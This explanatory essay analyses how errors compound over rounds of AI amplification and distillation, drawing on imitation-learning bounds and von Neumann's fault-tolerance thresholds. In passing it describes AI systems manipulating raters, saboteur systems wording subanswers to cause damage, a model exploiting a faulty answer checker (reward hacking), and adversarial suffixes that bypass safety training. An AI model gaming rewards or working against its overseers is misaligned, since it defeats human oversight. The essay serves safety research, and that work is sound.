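# How errors accumulate when AI systems are repeatedly amplified and distilled

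## The repeated loop and the three ways it can fail

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems to do tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the learner is doing. For the game of Go, a computer can calculate the signal from the final score, and for labelling photographs, a person can supply it. Nobody can supply it directly for designing a city's transit network or defending a large computer network, because the results take years to appear or there is too much material for one person to take in. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building the signal in stages. A person who cannot do the whole task can often split it into parts. An AI system that has learned to do the parts helps that person do the whole task, and a new system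 then learns from the result.

Iterated amplification was motivated by a worry about proxies. When the real goal is hard to measure, developers tend to train on something measurable that correlates with it, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. In iterated amplification, the goal remains implicit in the decisions a person makes about how to split a question and weigh the answers. But the cycle has to run many times before the system can do anything impressive, and each run starts from what the last one produced, including its mistakes.

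### One round, step by step

Christiano and his co-authors use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The overseer, whose answers train the next system, can be a human, an AI system or a combination of them. Here it is a human planner. The planner first breaks the choice into smaller questions about which design serves passengers better, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of the current system answers each question. The planner reads the answers, decides how much a lower cost should count against poorer service, and gives a verdict.

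In amplification, an overseer uses many calls to the current system to answer a question that neither could answer alone. Even if this works, each answer takes several calls and a person's attention. Distillation avoids this by training a new, faster system on many questions paired with the overseer's final answers, so that it learns to answer directly. The new system doesn't have to write out the subquestions, and it may reach its answers in a quite different way from the overseer. So an overseer who approved every step of splitting up the questions has not approved the process the new system uses to answer them.

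One amplification step followed by one distillation step makes a round. In the next round the planner has better assistants. Comparing two transit designs used to take a whole team, and now a single call does it, so the planner can move up to a question such as how the city should spend its transport budget over twenty years, with the comparison of designs as one subquestion among several. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, writes A[0] for the first system, which simply learns to imitate the human H, and A[n] for the system after n rounds. In that notation the whole method fits on a line:

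A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the same human in every round, but H's assistants change. Suppose each question splits into ten subquestions. A[0] imitates one person. A[1] imitates a person with ten assistants, or eleven people in all. A[2] imitates a person with ten assistants who each do the work of eleven people, which makes 111, and A[3] imitates 1,111. Of those 1,111, only the person at the top is real. Models stand in for the other 1,110, and the quality of the final answer depends mostly on them.

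### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small problems with known solutions, which the learner never saw. One was to follow a permutation, a rule that reorders 64 items, through up to 63 repetitions. The others were to find the value of one variable in a chain of definitions, add up a function over every input that fits a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and find the root of the tree that contains a given node.

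A short hand-written program took the place of the human. Asked where an item ends up after twelve repetitions of the permutation, it asked the current system where the item is after six, then asked where *that* item goes after six more. Four processes ran side by side:

1. The program answered sampled questions with the current system's help, and the researchers recorded each of its decisions.
2. A second network learned to predict those decisions, so that the program itself (in a real application, the expensive human) had to step in less often.
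3. This imitation overseer, again with the current system's help, answered a much larger number of questions.
4. The system trained on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At first the subanswers were noise, but the overseer could follow a permutation for two or three steps without help, and the system learned to copy those answers. This made slightly longer questions answerable, and the process repeated with longer and longer questions.

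The system learned all five tasks almost as fast as an ordinary learner that saw the correct answers, but used roughly twice the computation per question. The loop took less of the overseer's time, calling the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas the ordinary learner needed tens of millions of correct examples. Training also stayed stable, even though the system's training target changed whenever the system improved. To help with this, the researchers had the overseer consult an average of the system's recent versions instead of the newest one.

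The paper acknowledges several limits of its experiments. A program split the questions, so the results are not evidence that people can split interesting real tasks, or that a network could learn their messier ways of doing so. The problems all had answers a computer could work out, whereas the method is meant for problems without such answers. The system learned by imitation, but the researchers suspected that many important applications would instead have it maximise a reward derived from the overseer. The training questions already covered every subquestion that could come up, which in practice the designer would have to arrange. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being in its very early stages and left experiments with real people for later.

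Two other features of the set-up matter as much for errors. Questions at the lowest level, such as where an item goes in one step, always received the correct answer from outside the system. In the network problem, the program used such questions to test whether a proposed first step was a neighbour of the starting point, and it returned a question mark if not. This is a small outside check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on the system in training. A single model also kept training on easy and hard questions together, so later training could still correct a wrong answer it had learned early. A chain of separate models, each finished before the next begins, has neither protection unless its designers build it in. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the loop can start working, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform over fifty rounds with a fallible overseer.

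Researchers now treat iterated amplification as one of a family of methods called amplified or scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of AI systems. Amplified oversight is the first step of Google DeepMind's plan against misalignment, but in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect to work mostly on debate, where two copies of a system show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the field as largely theoretical so far, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

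### Random failures

A random failure occurs with some small probability on any call, whatever the question. This probability is called the failure rate and is usually written ε. For example, an assistant might give a bad answer one time in a thousand, with no pattern to the bad ones.

The permutation task shows how such failures affect a round. When Christiano and colleagues separated their results by how many levels of splitting a question needed, they found that accuracy fell in both halves of the cycle. The system was always a little less accurate than the amplified overseer it was learning to imitate. The amplified overseer was slightly less accurate at each level than the system was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. In the earlier twelve-step question, if the first subanswer names the wrong item, the second question starts from the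 wrong place. Because a permutation never sends two items to the same place, a correct answer to that second question then guarantees a wrong final answer.

An accuracy figure does not show whether the network makes errors at random or gets the same questions wrong every time. The remedy depends heavily on which it is. If the errors are random and independent, taking the majority answer from three copies will correct most of them.

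### Inputs that reliably cause failure

Some failures depend on the input rather than on chance. A system may behave well on almost every input but badly, nearly every time, on a particular one. Shah and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zou and co-authors, who used automated search to find strings of text that get past a language model's safety training when added to the end of a harmful request. The same string works on many different requests. Voting among three copies of the model does not help, because they all have the same weakness and will fail together.

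An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of this problem. A more useful measure is how hard such an input is to find. An amplified system can fail this way without an attacker, because its copies constantly pass text to one another and one may produce a harmful string by accident.

Human raters have weaknesses too. Shah and colleagues discuss evidence that raters may favour longer answers regardless of quality and tend to endorse answers that match their own views. A system that learns to imitate such a rater picks up the same weaknesses. If it learns to maximise the rater's approval instead, training becomes a search for whatever the rater wrongly approves of. The choice between imitation and reward in the distillation step is therefore a safety decision as well as a technical one.

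### Drift

Drift is a change in behaviour or values that builds up over rounds without anyone choosing it. It may not produce any single output that anyone would call a failure. The norm shifts, so every system can pass a test that compares it only with its immediate predecessor.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real case. After the company launched GPT‑5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, and by GPT‑5.4 the habit was hard to miss. OpenAI traced it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". In 76 per cent of the datasets the company audited, the training reward for sounding nerdy tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread beyond that personality, as mentions grew at nearly the same relative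 rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

Distillation comes in when developers reuse answers that a model wrote during training as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT‑5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT‑5.4 had. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding tool, Codex, for the model to hold back on mentioning them.

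This is one company's account of its own models, and it doesn't include a figure for how much of GPT‑5.5's habit came from the reused answers. The mechanism is still worrying, because a reward nobody examined closely produced a side effect that looked harmless, and training data carried it forward. The overuse of "goblin" was also about the easiest kind of drift to catch, since anyone can count a word. Counting words wouldn't reveal that a model had become slightly more willing to agree with the user or skip a tedious check.

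### Why a good first system does not settle the matter

If A[0] is safe and each later system is trained only to reproduce what a person and some safe assistants would do, the argument that the whole chain is safe still depends on two conditions holding in every round. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes both. Distillation must produce a system that behaves as its overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Amplification must combine well-behaved copies without the combination pursuing some other goal. The post offers these conditions as hopes about procedures that did not yet exist.

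The steps are hard to secure because each system helps produce the next one's training data. When A[0] gives the transit planner a wrong cost estimate and the planner misses it, the mistake enters A[1]'s training data as a correct answer. Nothing distinguishes it from the other answers, so A[1] learns it in the same way. The planner, who now asks larger questions, is also less likely to look at cost estimates at all. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable system might eventually choose the subquestions too, which would let it influence what the overseer thinks to ask. The tests that established A[0]'s good behaviour also go out of date, because later systems face questions that people cannot check, unlike those in the tests.

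AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, ran a similar cycle with great success. It used a slow search to improve on its network's choice of moves, trained the network to predict the improved choices, and repeated. But the rules of Go determined who won each game, so a flaw in the program's play eventually led to losses, even if it had lasted many rounds. Iterated amplification has no such outside check. Its only standard is how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and by the later rounds most of those answers come from the systems being trained.

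Errors don't have to accumulate along a chain, because corrections pass down the same way mistakes do. A planner with ten competent assistants may notice an error that one assistant working alone would have repeated, and the next system then learns the corrected answer. In the permutation task, accuracy on the shallowest questions quickly became nearly perfect, which gave the deeper questions reliable answers to build on. Anthropic's warning that misalignment could compound as models help build their successors concerns the opposite case, where each round adds more error than it removes. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on whether the chain's growth factor, the number by which one round multiplies the errors already present, is above or below one.

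## Calculating how fast uncorrected errors grow

Suppose an overseer combines ten decisions from a system that behaves badly 1% of the time, and any one bad decision spoils the result. All ten decisions are good with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the combination fails about 9.6% of the time. Christiano used this example in 2016 to show how amplification can make a system more capable but less reliable. The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that any single failure makes the whole process fail, which *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, states explicitly.

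The 9.6% figure also assumes that the ten decisions fail independently. If they always fail together, the combination fails only 1% of the time, and whatever the pattern of failures, the rate cannot exceed 10%. Shared faults therefore lower the combined failure rate, but they also keep the obvious remedy, voting among copies, from working.

### Ten calls in every round

Now let the overseer make ten calls to the current system in every round, and start with a system A[0] that fails once in a million decisions. Assume, generously, that the overseer never errs and that distillation adds no failures of its own. A[1] fails if any of ten A[0] decisions is bad, A[2] if any of a hundred is, and A[6] if any of a million is. After n rounds the failure rate is

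1 − (1 − ε)^(10^n)

If ε is one in a million, the probability of failure is 0.1% after three rounds, 1% after four, 9.5% after five, 63% after six and nearly 100% after seven.

While the failure rate is small, each round multiplies it by ten, so making A[0] ten times more reliable delays the growth by one round. A first system that fails once in a billion decisions reaches a 63% failure rate after nine rounds, compared with six for one that fails once in a million.

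How realistic it is to assume that one failure spoils everything depends on the kind of failure. In the permutation task of the 2018 experiment, one wrong subanswer was enough to ruin the final answer. The transit planner is less vulnerable because a cost estimate that is 2% too low will rarely change the verdict, and the planner may well notice one that is absurdly low. But Christiano was mainly worried about a system that works against its user. Such a system would word its subanswer to do as much damage as possible, so the assumption is pessimistic but fair in that case.

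### Being ε-close to a benign policy

Christiano defines a small failure rate in terms of policies, which are rules for how a system behaves on each input. A policy is benign if it does not work against its user on any input. A system, treated as a distribution over policies, is ε-close to benign if it is within total variation distance ε of some benign distribution.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, also give it as a sum:

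D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a benign assistant would recommend the first transit design 70% of the time and the second 30%. The real assistant recommends the first 69% of the time, the second 30%, and a sabotaged design the remaining 1%. The three probabilities differ by 1, 0 and 1 percentage points, and half the sum of these differences is 1 point. The probability of any event defined by the assistant's answer therefore differs by at most one percentage point between the two assistants. Christiano uses a simpler model, in which a weighted coin selects a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε.

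At most, these distances add. A procedure that makes ten calls to an ε-close system is within 10ε of the same procedure with ten benign calls. So if the procedure with ten benign calls is itself benign, the tree calculation still holds without any description of what the failures look like.

Under this definition, a benign policy must be benign on *every* input. A system that reliably gives a harmful answer to one particular question in a million is therefore not benign, and its distance from any benign distribution is 1, the maximum. The probability in ε is over the choice of policy, not the choice of question, so a low failure rate on a random test set does not establish ε-closeness.

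### Growth factor and added error

In practice overseers catch some errors and distillation adds new ones. A simple recursion allows for both:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b

Here e(t) is the error rate after t rounds, a is the growth factor, and b is the error that distillation adds each round. In the tree, a was 10 and b was zero. More generally, if the overseer makes k calls and each bad subanswer has probability s of spoiling the result, a is roughly k times s while errors are rare. An overseer who makes ten calls must therefore catch or neutralise more than nine in ten bad subanswers to bring the growth factor below one.

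If a is below one, the error settles at b/(1 − a), where each round removes as much error as it adds. With a = 0.5 and b = 1%, that level is 2%. A chain that starts with a 10% error rate falls to 6%, 4%, 3% and 2.5% over its first four rounds, and one that starts with no errors climbs towards 2%. If a is exactly one, nothing removes old errors and the total rises by b every round. If a is above one, the error grows exponentially until it is too high for the formula to apply. Each chain in the table starts with no errors and adds 1% a round.

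| Growth factor | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | settles at 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% | settles at 10% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | one more point every round |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 15.9% | 57.3% | failure becomes near certain |

After five rounds, the last three chains have similar error rates. A test of 300 questions that finds a 5% error rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so developers could not use it to distinguish a chain whose error rate will level off from one whose error rate will keep growing. They could measure the growth factor better by planting known errors in one round and counting how many reach the next.

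The growth factor also determines where checking is most useful. At 0.5, only about a thousandth of the starting error is left after ten rounds, so improving the chain means making distillation more accurate. At 1.1, an error from the first of twenty rounds has grown about sixfold by the last, so early mistakes do the most damage.

However, a and b may not stay constant. As the questions go beyond what the overseer can check, a larger share of bad subanswers will get through, and a chain's error growth factor can rise from below one to above one even if the procedure stays the same.

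### Errors that cancel and errors that add

The recursion suits failures like sabotage, where a second bad decision does not undo the first. Errors in estimates can partly cancel, because they can go in either direction. If every round shifts a cost estimate up or down by one percentage point at random, the estimate is typically about 5 points off after 25 rounds, because the typical total of random shifts grows with the square root of their number. If every round shifts it down by one point, the estimate is 25 points too low.

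Averaging within a single round also reduces random errors but not systematic ones. A planner who averages independent estimates from ten assistants cuts the random error to about a third, but if all ten learned to leave out maintenance costs, the average leaves out those costs too. A systematic error much smaller than the random ones can therefore dominate after enough rounds.

### Long tasks and the square of their length

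Errors can also compound within one task. Several years before Christiano described reliability amplification, researchers worked this out for imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations.

Suppose a system learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, and picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the driver met. After a mistake, the car is closer to the edge of the road than the driver ever was. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the system may keep making mistakes until the end. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step one can lead to T mistakes in total, a first mistake at step two can lead to T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each by ε and adding them up gives an average of about εT²/2 mistakes per run. Ross and Bagnell proved an upper limit of εT² on the expected number of extra mistakes, and *A Reduction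 of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this limit and describes it as tight. With a 0.1% error rate and 100 steps, the system would average 0.1 mistakes per run if it recovered immediately after each one, and about five if it never recovered.

The total error can't exceed the task's length, H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the limit as min{H, εH²}. It attributes the H² term to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes.

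The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger, gives the learner practice at getting back on track. The learner drives, the expert labels every situation it got into with the right action, and the learner trains on those examples together with all the earlier ones. Then the cycle repeats. The extra cost falls to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver can always straighten the car within three steps, u is about 3, and the 100-step example costs at most 0.3 instead of 10. If one mistake puts the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T and DAgger guarantees nothing better than plain imitation. (Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, which may be higher.)

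In iterated amplification, the overseer would do the equivalent by answering the questions that copies of the new system actually send one another, rather than questions a designer thought of beforehand.

### What later work has revised

Whether the reward lost to errors grows with the square of task length depends partly on how the learner trains. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners that train on log loss, a penalty that grows as the learner assigns less probability to what the expert did. Language models are usually trained on examples this way. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the lost reward grows only in proportion to task length, and it does not grow with length at all if the total reward for a task has a fixed ceiling. The result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step and to be capable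 of representing the expert's behaviour exactly. Under those conditions, feedback on the learner's own runs brings no general improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on language models. They used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert, then trained the original base model on the expert's answers. This student matched the expert on number puzzles and mathematics problems. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them, gave no further gain. When the teacher was a much stronger model of a different kind, the student that only copied answers fell well short. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback on the student's own work helps mainly when the student cannot represent its teacher, and that error accumulation is not the main reason it helps.

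This is only partly reassuring for iterated amplification, because the teacher is an overseer that can call the current system many times, and the student has to reach the same answer in one call. Later rounds could easily require the student to learn something it can't represent.

The teacher may also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert that acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws a random action from a noise distribution. This is much like Christiano's weighted coin, but with a new toss at every step. The learner tries to match the expert without the noise. If it learns only from recorded demonstrations, the number it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps in the task, because flawless runs become exponentially rare as tasks get longer. At a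 1% noise rate, this factor is about 3 for a task of 100 steps and about 24,000 for a task of 1,000. If the expert comments on the learner's own runs, the number needed grows at most polynomially.

In their experiment, a small student model learned to add 31 numbers from a teacher that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which it wrote only noise. Copying demonstrations taught the student nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher, and standard on-policy distillation did no better. A variant in which the student always wrote its most likely answer reached perfect accuracy. The theory assumes that the noise is either known in advance or spread thinly over many possible actions. A teacher that repeatedly makes the same mistake meets neither condition, and the student may then be unable to distinguish that mistake from what it is supposed to learn.

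The improved results also rely on discrete choices such as words or chess moves. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, a smooth, simple imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent this. The kind of system iterated amplification would use can therefore avoid compounding errors in long tasks, but only under conditions that someone has to check.

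### Copying the overseer or learning from its rewards

If the new system copies the overseer, as assumed so far, an overseer that fails 1% of the time produces a system that fails about 1% of the time. Christiano pointed out that the same overseer does less harm if it rewards the system's answers instead. Suppose it should give 1 to a good answer and 0 to a harmful one, and gets this backwards 1% of the time. On average the good answer earns 0.99 and the harmful one 0.01. A system that maximises its average reward will choose the good answer every time.

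Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive the general result. If each batch of answers to a question has its rewards reversed with probability p, the expected learning signal is multiplied by 1 − 2p. The signal therefore still points the right way when p is below one half. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. With a fifth of the batches reversed, its average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards, whereas a model trained to imitate a teacher that was wrong a fifth of the time would have done far worse. With 30% reversed, the score stayed within about two points. The uncertainty ranges allow for larger losses than these.

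When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections have different rates, the corresponding factor is J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. In theory, that level is J = 0, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals. But one model covered in the survey, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, when J was still 0.4.

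Christiano's argument depends on the overseer's failures being unrelated to the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they are related. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers and built faults into the program that marked the answers. Random faults only slowed learning. When the program accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct marking. A fault triggered by "Certainly" did less damage because the model could open with that word and still do the arithmetic.

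These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned, not on the starting error rate. In another of their tests, the marker accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it passed nearly every wrong answer. In the recursion, reward training can push the growth factor for random overseer errors towards zero while multiplying an exploitable error many times in a single round.

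Wrong answer keys fall in between. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that a wrong key affects training only if the model produces the same wrong answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Keys that match the model's most common mistakes are therefore the dangerous ones, and the findings on them conflict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found results close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of such keys. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite, and Gupta and Joshi put the losses at 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points when every key was wrong. An overseer assisted by earlier versions of the learner is quite likely to share the learner's most common mistakes.

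The argument also requires rewards to have an upper limit. If a confused overseer awards 1,000 instead of 1 in 1% of cases, the average shifts by about 10, which is much larger than any real difference between answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this for reward errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are not especially rare. Some policies then earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the model they started from, even with a penalty for straying far from that model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they expected that future sources of reward might not.

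Even a distortion capped at 0.01 can reverse the order of two answers whose true values differ by less than that, so the cap protects only against actions that are clearly worse than the alternatives. Christiano added that if reinforcement learning cannot find the best policy precisely enough, a real chance of a bad decision may remain after training, and the next amplification step could make that chance too large.

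## What fault-tolerant computing proves about error thresholds

Computer designers faced accumulating errors long before machine learning. Early computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire, and a long calculation passed its results through many of them. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out when a machine can be dependable even though all its parts sometimes fail.

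In his model, a gate takes a few inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs a 0 or a 1. With probability ε it outputs the wrong value, independently of everything else in the machine. If nothing corrects these faults, a stored bit that passes through one gate per step is still correct after s steps with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε at 1%, that probability is 57% after 100 steps, so the stored value is by then only weakly correlated with the original.

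### Voting with a gate that can fail

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a computation and feed their results into a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of its inputs share. But the majority gate also fails with probability ε.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the vote goes the wrong way with probability 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the vote goes the wrong way and the gate works, or if the vote goes the right way and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

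p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The designer can then make three copies of this whole arrangement and vote again, so that p′ becomes the new p.

The error stops changing when p′ equals p. This always happens at p = ½, because a vote among coin flips is another coin flip. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

p = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting moves every starting error below one half towards the smaller solution. At ε = 1/6, both solutions merge with the one at one half. Above 1/6, the expression under the root is negative, so one half is the only solution left, and repeated voting moves even a small starting error towards it.

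If ε = 1% and each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028. Multiplying by 1 − 2ε = 0.98 and adding ε = 0.01 gives about 3.74%. The table continues this calculation and compares it with the same one for a gate above the threshold.

| Layers of voting | Error with ε = 1% | Error with ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.74% | 21.7% |
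| 2 | 1.40% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 1.06% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 33.7% |
| In the long run | 1.03% | 50% |

The error in the middle column settles at 1.03% because the last gate fails 1% of the time whatever it receives, and bad votes add the other 0.03 percentage points. Close to this level, each layer multiplies any excess error by 6ε, which is 0.06 here. The factor 6ε corresponds to the growth factor in the earlier recursion, and it reaches one exactly at the threshold.

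Voting among more copies can compensate for less reliable copies. A formula derived in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) implies that if the voting gate fails 1% of the time, 55 independent copies, each wrong 30% of the time, are enough to bring the error below 2%.

### From 0.73% to one in six

Voting preserves an answer but doesn't compute anything new. The inputs to a computing gate usually stand for different things, so a majority vote among them can't correct an error, and any wrong input may make the output wrong. If the gate fails with probability ε and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability p, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3p. Von Neumann alternated layers of computing with layers of voting, and showed that the voting can stop errors from accumulating if ε is below 0.73%. To hold the final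 error at 2%, he needed gates that fail no more than 0.41% of the time.

He noted that repeating the vote before each computing step would relax this limit. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) puts the relaxed limit at 9.47%. At that level, each input is still wrong 13.5% of the time even if the vote is repeated without limit, and ε + 3p reaches one half.

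Hajek and Weller then found the exact limit. The computing gate needed only two inputs, so they used the third for a second copy of one of them, which gave some protection during the computing step itself. They also calculated the resulting error exactly instead of adding up the worst cases. With these changes, the construction works for any ε below 1/6. They also proved that no choice of three-input gates works at 1/6 or above. A function of very many variables needs a deep tree of gates, so at least one variable has to pass through many gates on its way to the output. Majority voting is the best way to preserve that variable's value, but it fails once ε reaches 1/6.

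Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs k. The threshold is

½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It rises towards one half as k grows. Even numbers of inputs are harder to analyse because votes can tie, but Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, settled the case of two inputs at (3 − √7)/4.

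| Construction | Largest tolerable ε | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs, one vote per computing step (von Neumann) | 0.73% | Enough, but not the best possible |
| Three inputs, repeated votes | 9.47% | Enough, but not the best possible |
| Formulas with two-input gates (Unger) | 8.86% | Exact |
| Formulas with three-input gates (Hajek and Weller) | 16.7% | Exact |
| Formulas with five-input gates (Evans and Schulman) | 23.3% | Exact |

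In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the chance of error stays below some fixed number under one half, however large the computation. When three-input gates fail 15% of the time, which is below the threshold, the error rate under repeated voting settles at 31%.

The 1/6 threshold also assumes gates that fail with probability exactly ε, which Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable". If ε is only an upper limit on each gate's failure rate, the threshold lies somewhere between 8.4% and 16.7%. That range is the better comparison for an AI system, because its failure rate varies from question to question.

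### Formulas and circuits

The exact thresholds apply to formulas, in which each gate sends its output to only one other gate. A formula that needs the same intermediate result twice has to compute it twice, with fresh faults each time. In a general circuit, one gate can send its output to many others. This avoids repeating the computation, but a single fault then reaches several places, and the errors there are no longer independent. Nobody has found the exact threshold for circuits. Evans and Schulman earlier proved that for gates with k inputs it can't be above ½ − 1/(2√k), which is about 21% for three inputs, and *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) still cites that bound.

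Amplification resembles a formula in that each subquestion gets its own call. But every call goes to the same distilled model, so a mistake in that model can turn up in every branch. In this respect, a round is more like a circuit in which one faulty gate feeds all the others.

### Spreading one answer over many parts

The 1% floor exists because a single wire carries the final answer. Von Neumann removed it by sending each value along a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. A faulty gate now spoils only one wire, and after each computing step a restoring layer brings the bundle closer to agreement. With ε at 0.5%, he estimated that an operation would malfunction about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, and about twice in ten billion operations with 10,000. This design works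 only if ε is below 1.07%.

Nested error-correcting codes, which designers of quantum computers rely on, apply the same idea in levels. *Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerance* explains that a code that can correct one error turns an error rate p into at most Cp², where C depends on the design. This reduces the error if p is below the threshold 1/C. Encoding every part of the code in the same code applies the bound again, so after L levels the error is at most (1/C)(Cp)^(2^L), which falls doubly exponentially below the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and p at 0.1%, four levels give one in 10,000, one in a million, one in 10¹⁰ and one in 10¹⁸. With p at 2%, the same formula gives 4% and then 16%, so adding levels makes the error worse. The overhead is moderate. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* describes a code that needs seven physical units per protected unit, so two levels need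 49. There is no universal threshold, because it depends on the kind of noise, the gates and the code, as *Quantum Computing* (2019) points out.

### Whether a training round meets the assumptions

The theorems require independent faults, a single right answer at each step, faulty parts that are no more capable than working ones, and redundancy that stays practical. A round of amplification and distillation only partly meets these conditions.

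**Independent faults.** Von Neumann himself called it unrealistic to assume a constant failure rate that doesn't depend on a gate's inputs or history. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) assumes only that the probability of faults in all of m chosen places is at most p^m. That allows some dependence between faults but effectively rules out a common cause. If ten copies all fail together once in a thousand decisions, p would have to be at least about 50%. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls copies of one distilled model "a maximally correlated ensemble". Christiano argues in *universality and security amplification* that if copies turn bad only by rare chance, a group is very unlikely to contain two bad ones, but he warns that this doesn't hold in some situations.

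The faults in these models are also temporary, so a gate that misfires at one step works normally at the next. Distillation can train a mistake into an AI model's weights, where it stays. Von Neumann saw a similar danger in circuits that feed a gate's output back to the same gate, because such a circuit "remembers its mistakes". He shuffled the wires between layers to prevent this, but making more copies of the same AI model involves no such shuffling.

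Some subquestions have only one right answer. In the permutation task, an item is in one place after six repetitions, so copies that answer correctly will agree. But three good assistants asked to design a transit network may produce three different good designs, with no majority.

The theory carries over well to tasks with a right answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that a chain of language-model calls can be as reliable as desired if, at every step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one by some margin. With a margin of 50 percentage points and ten possible wrong answers, 111 independent samples per step keep the total chance of failure below 1% over 1,000 steps, and 166 are enough for a million steps. Ordinary software can count identical answers almost perfectly, so the voting gate's ε and the resulting error floor are close to zero. If a model has to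 judge whether two differently worded answers agree, the voting gate becomes fallible again.

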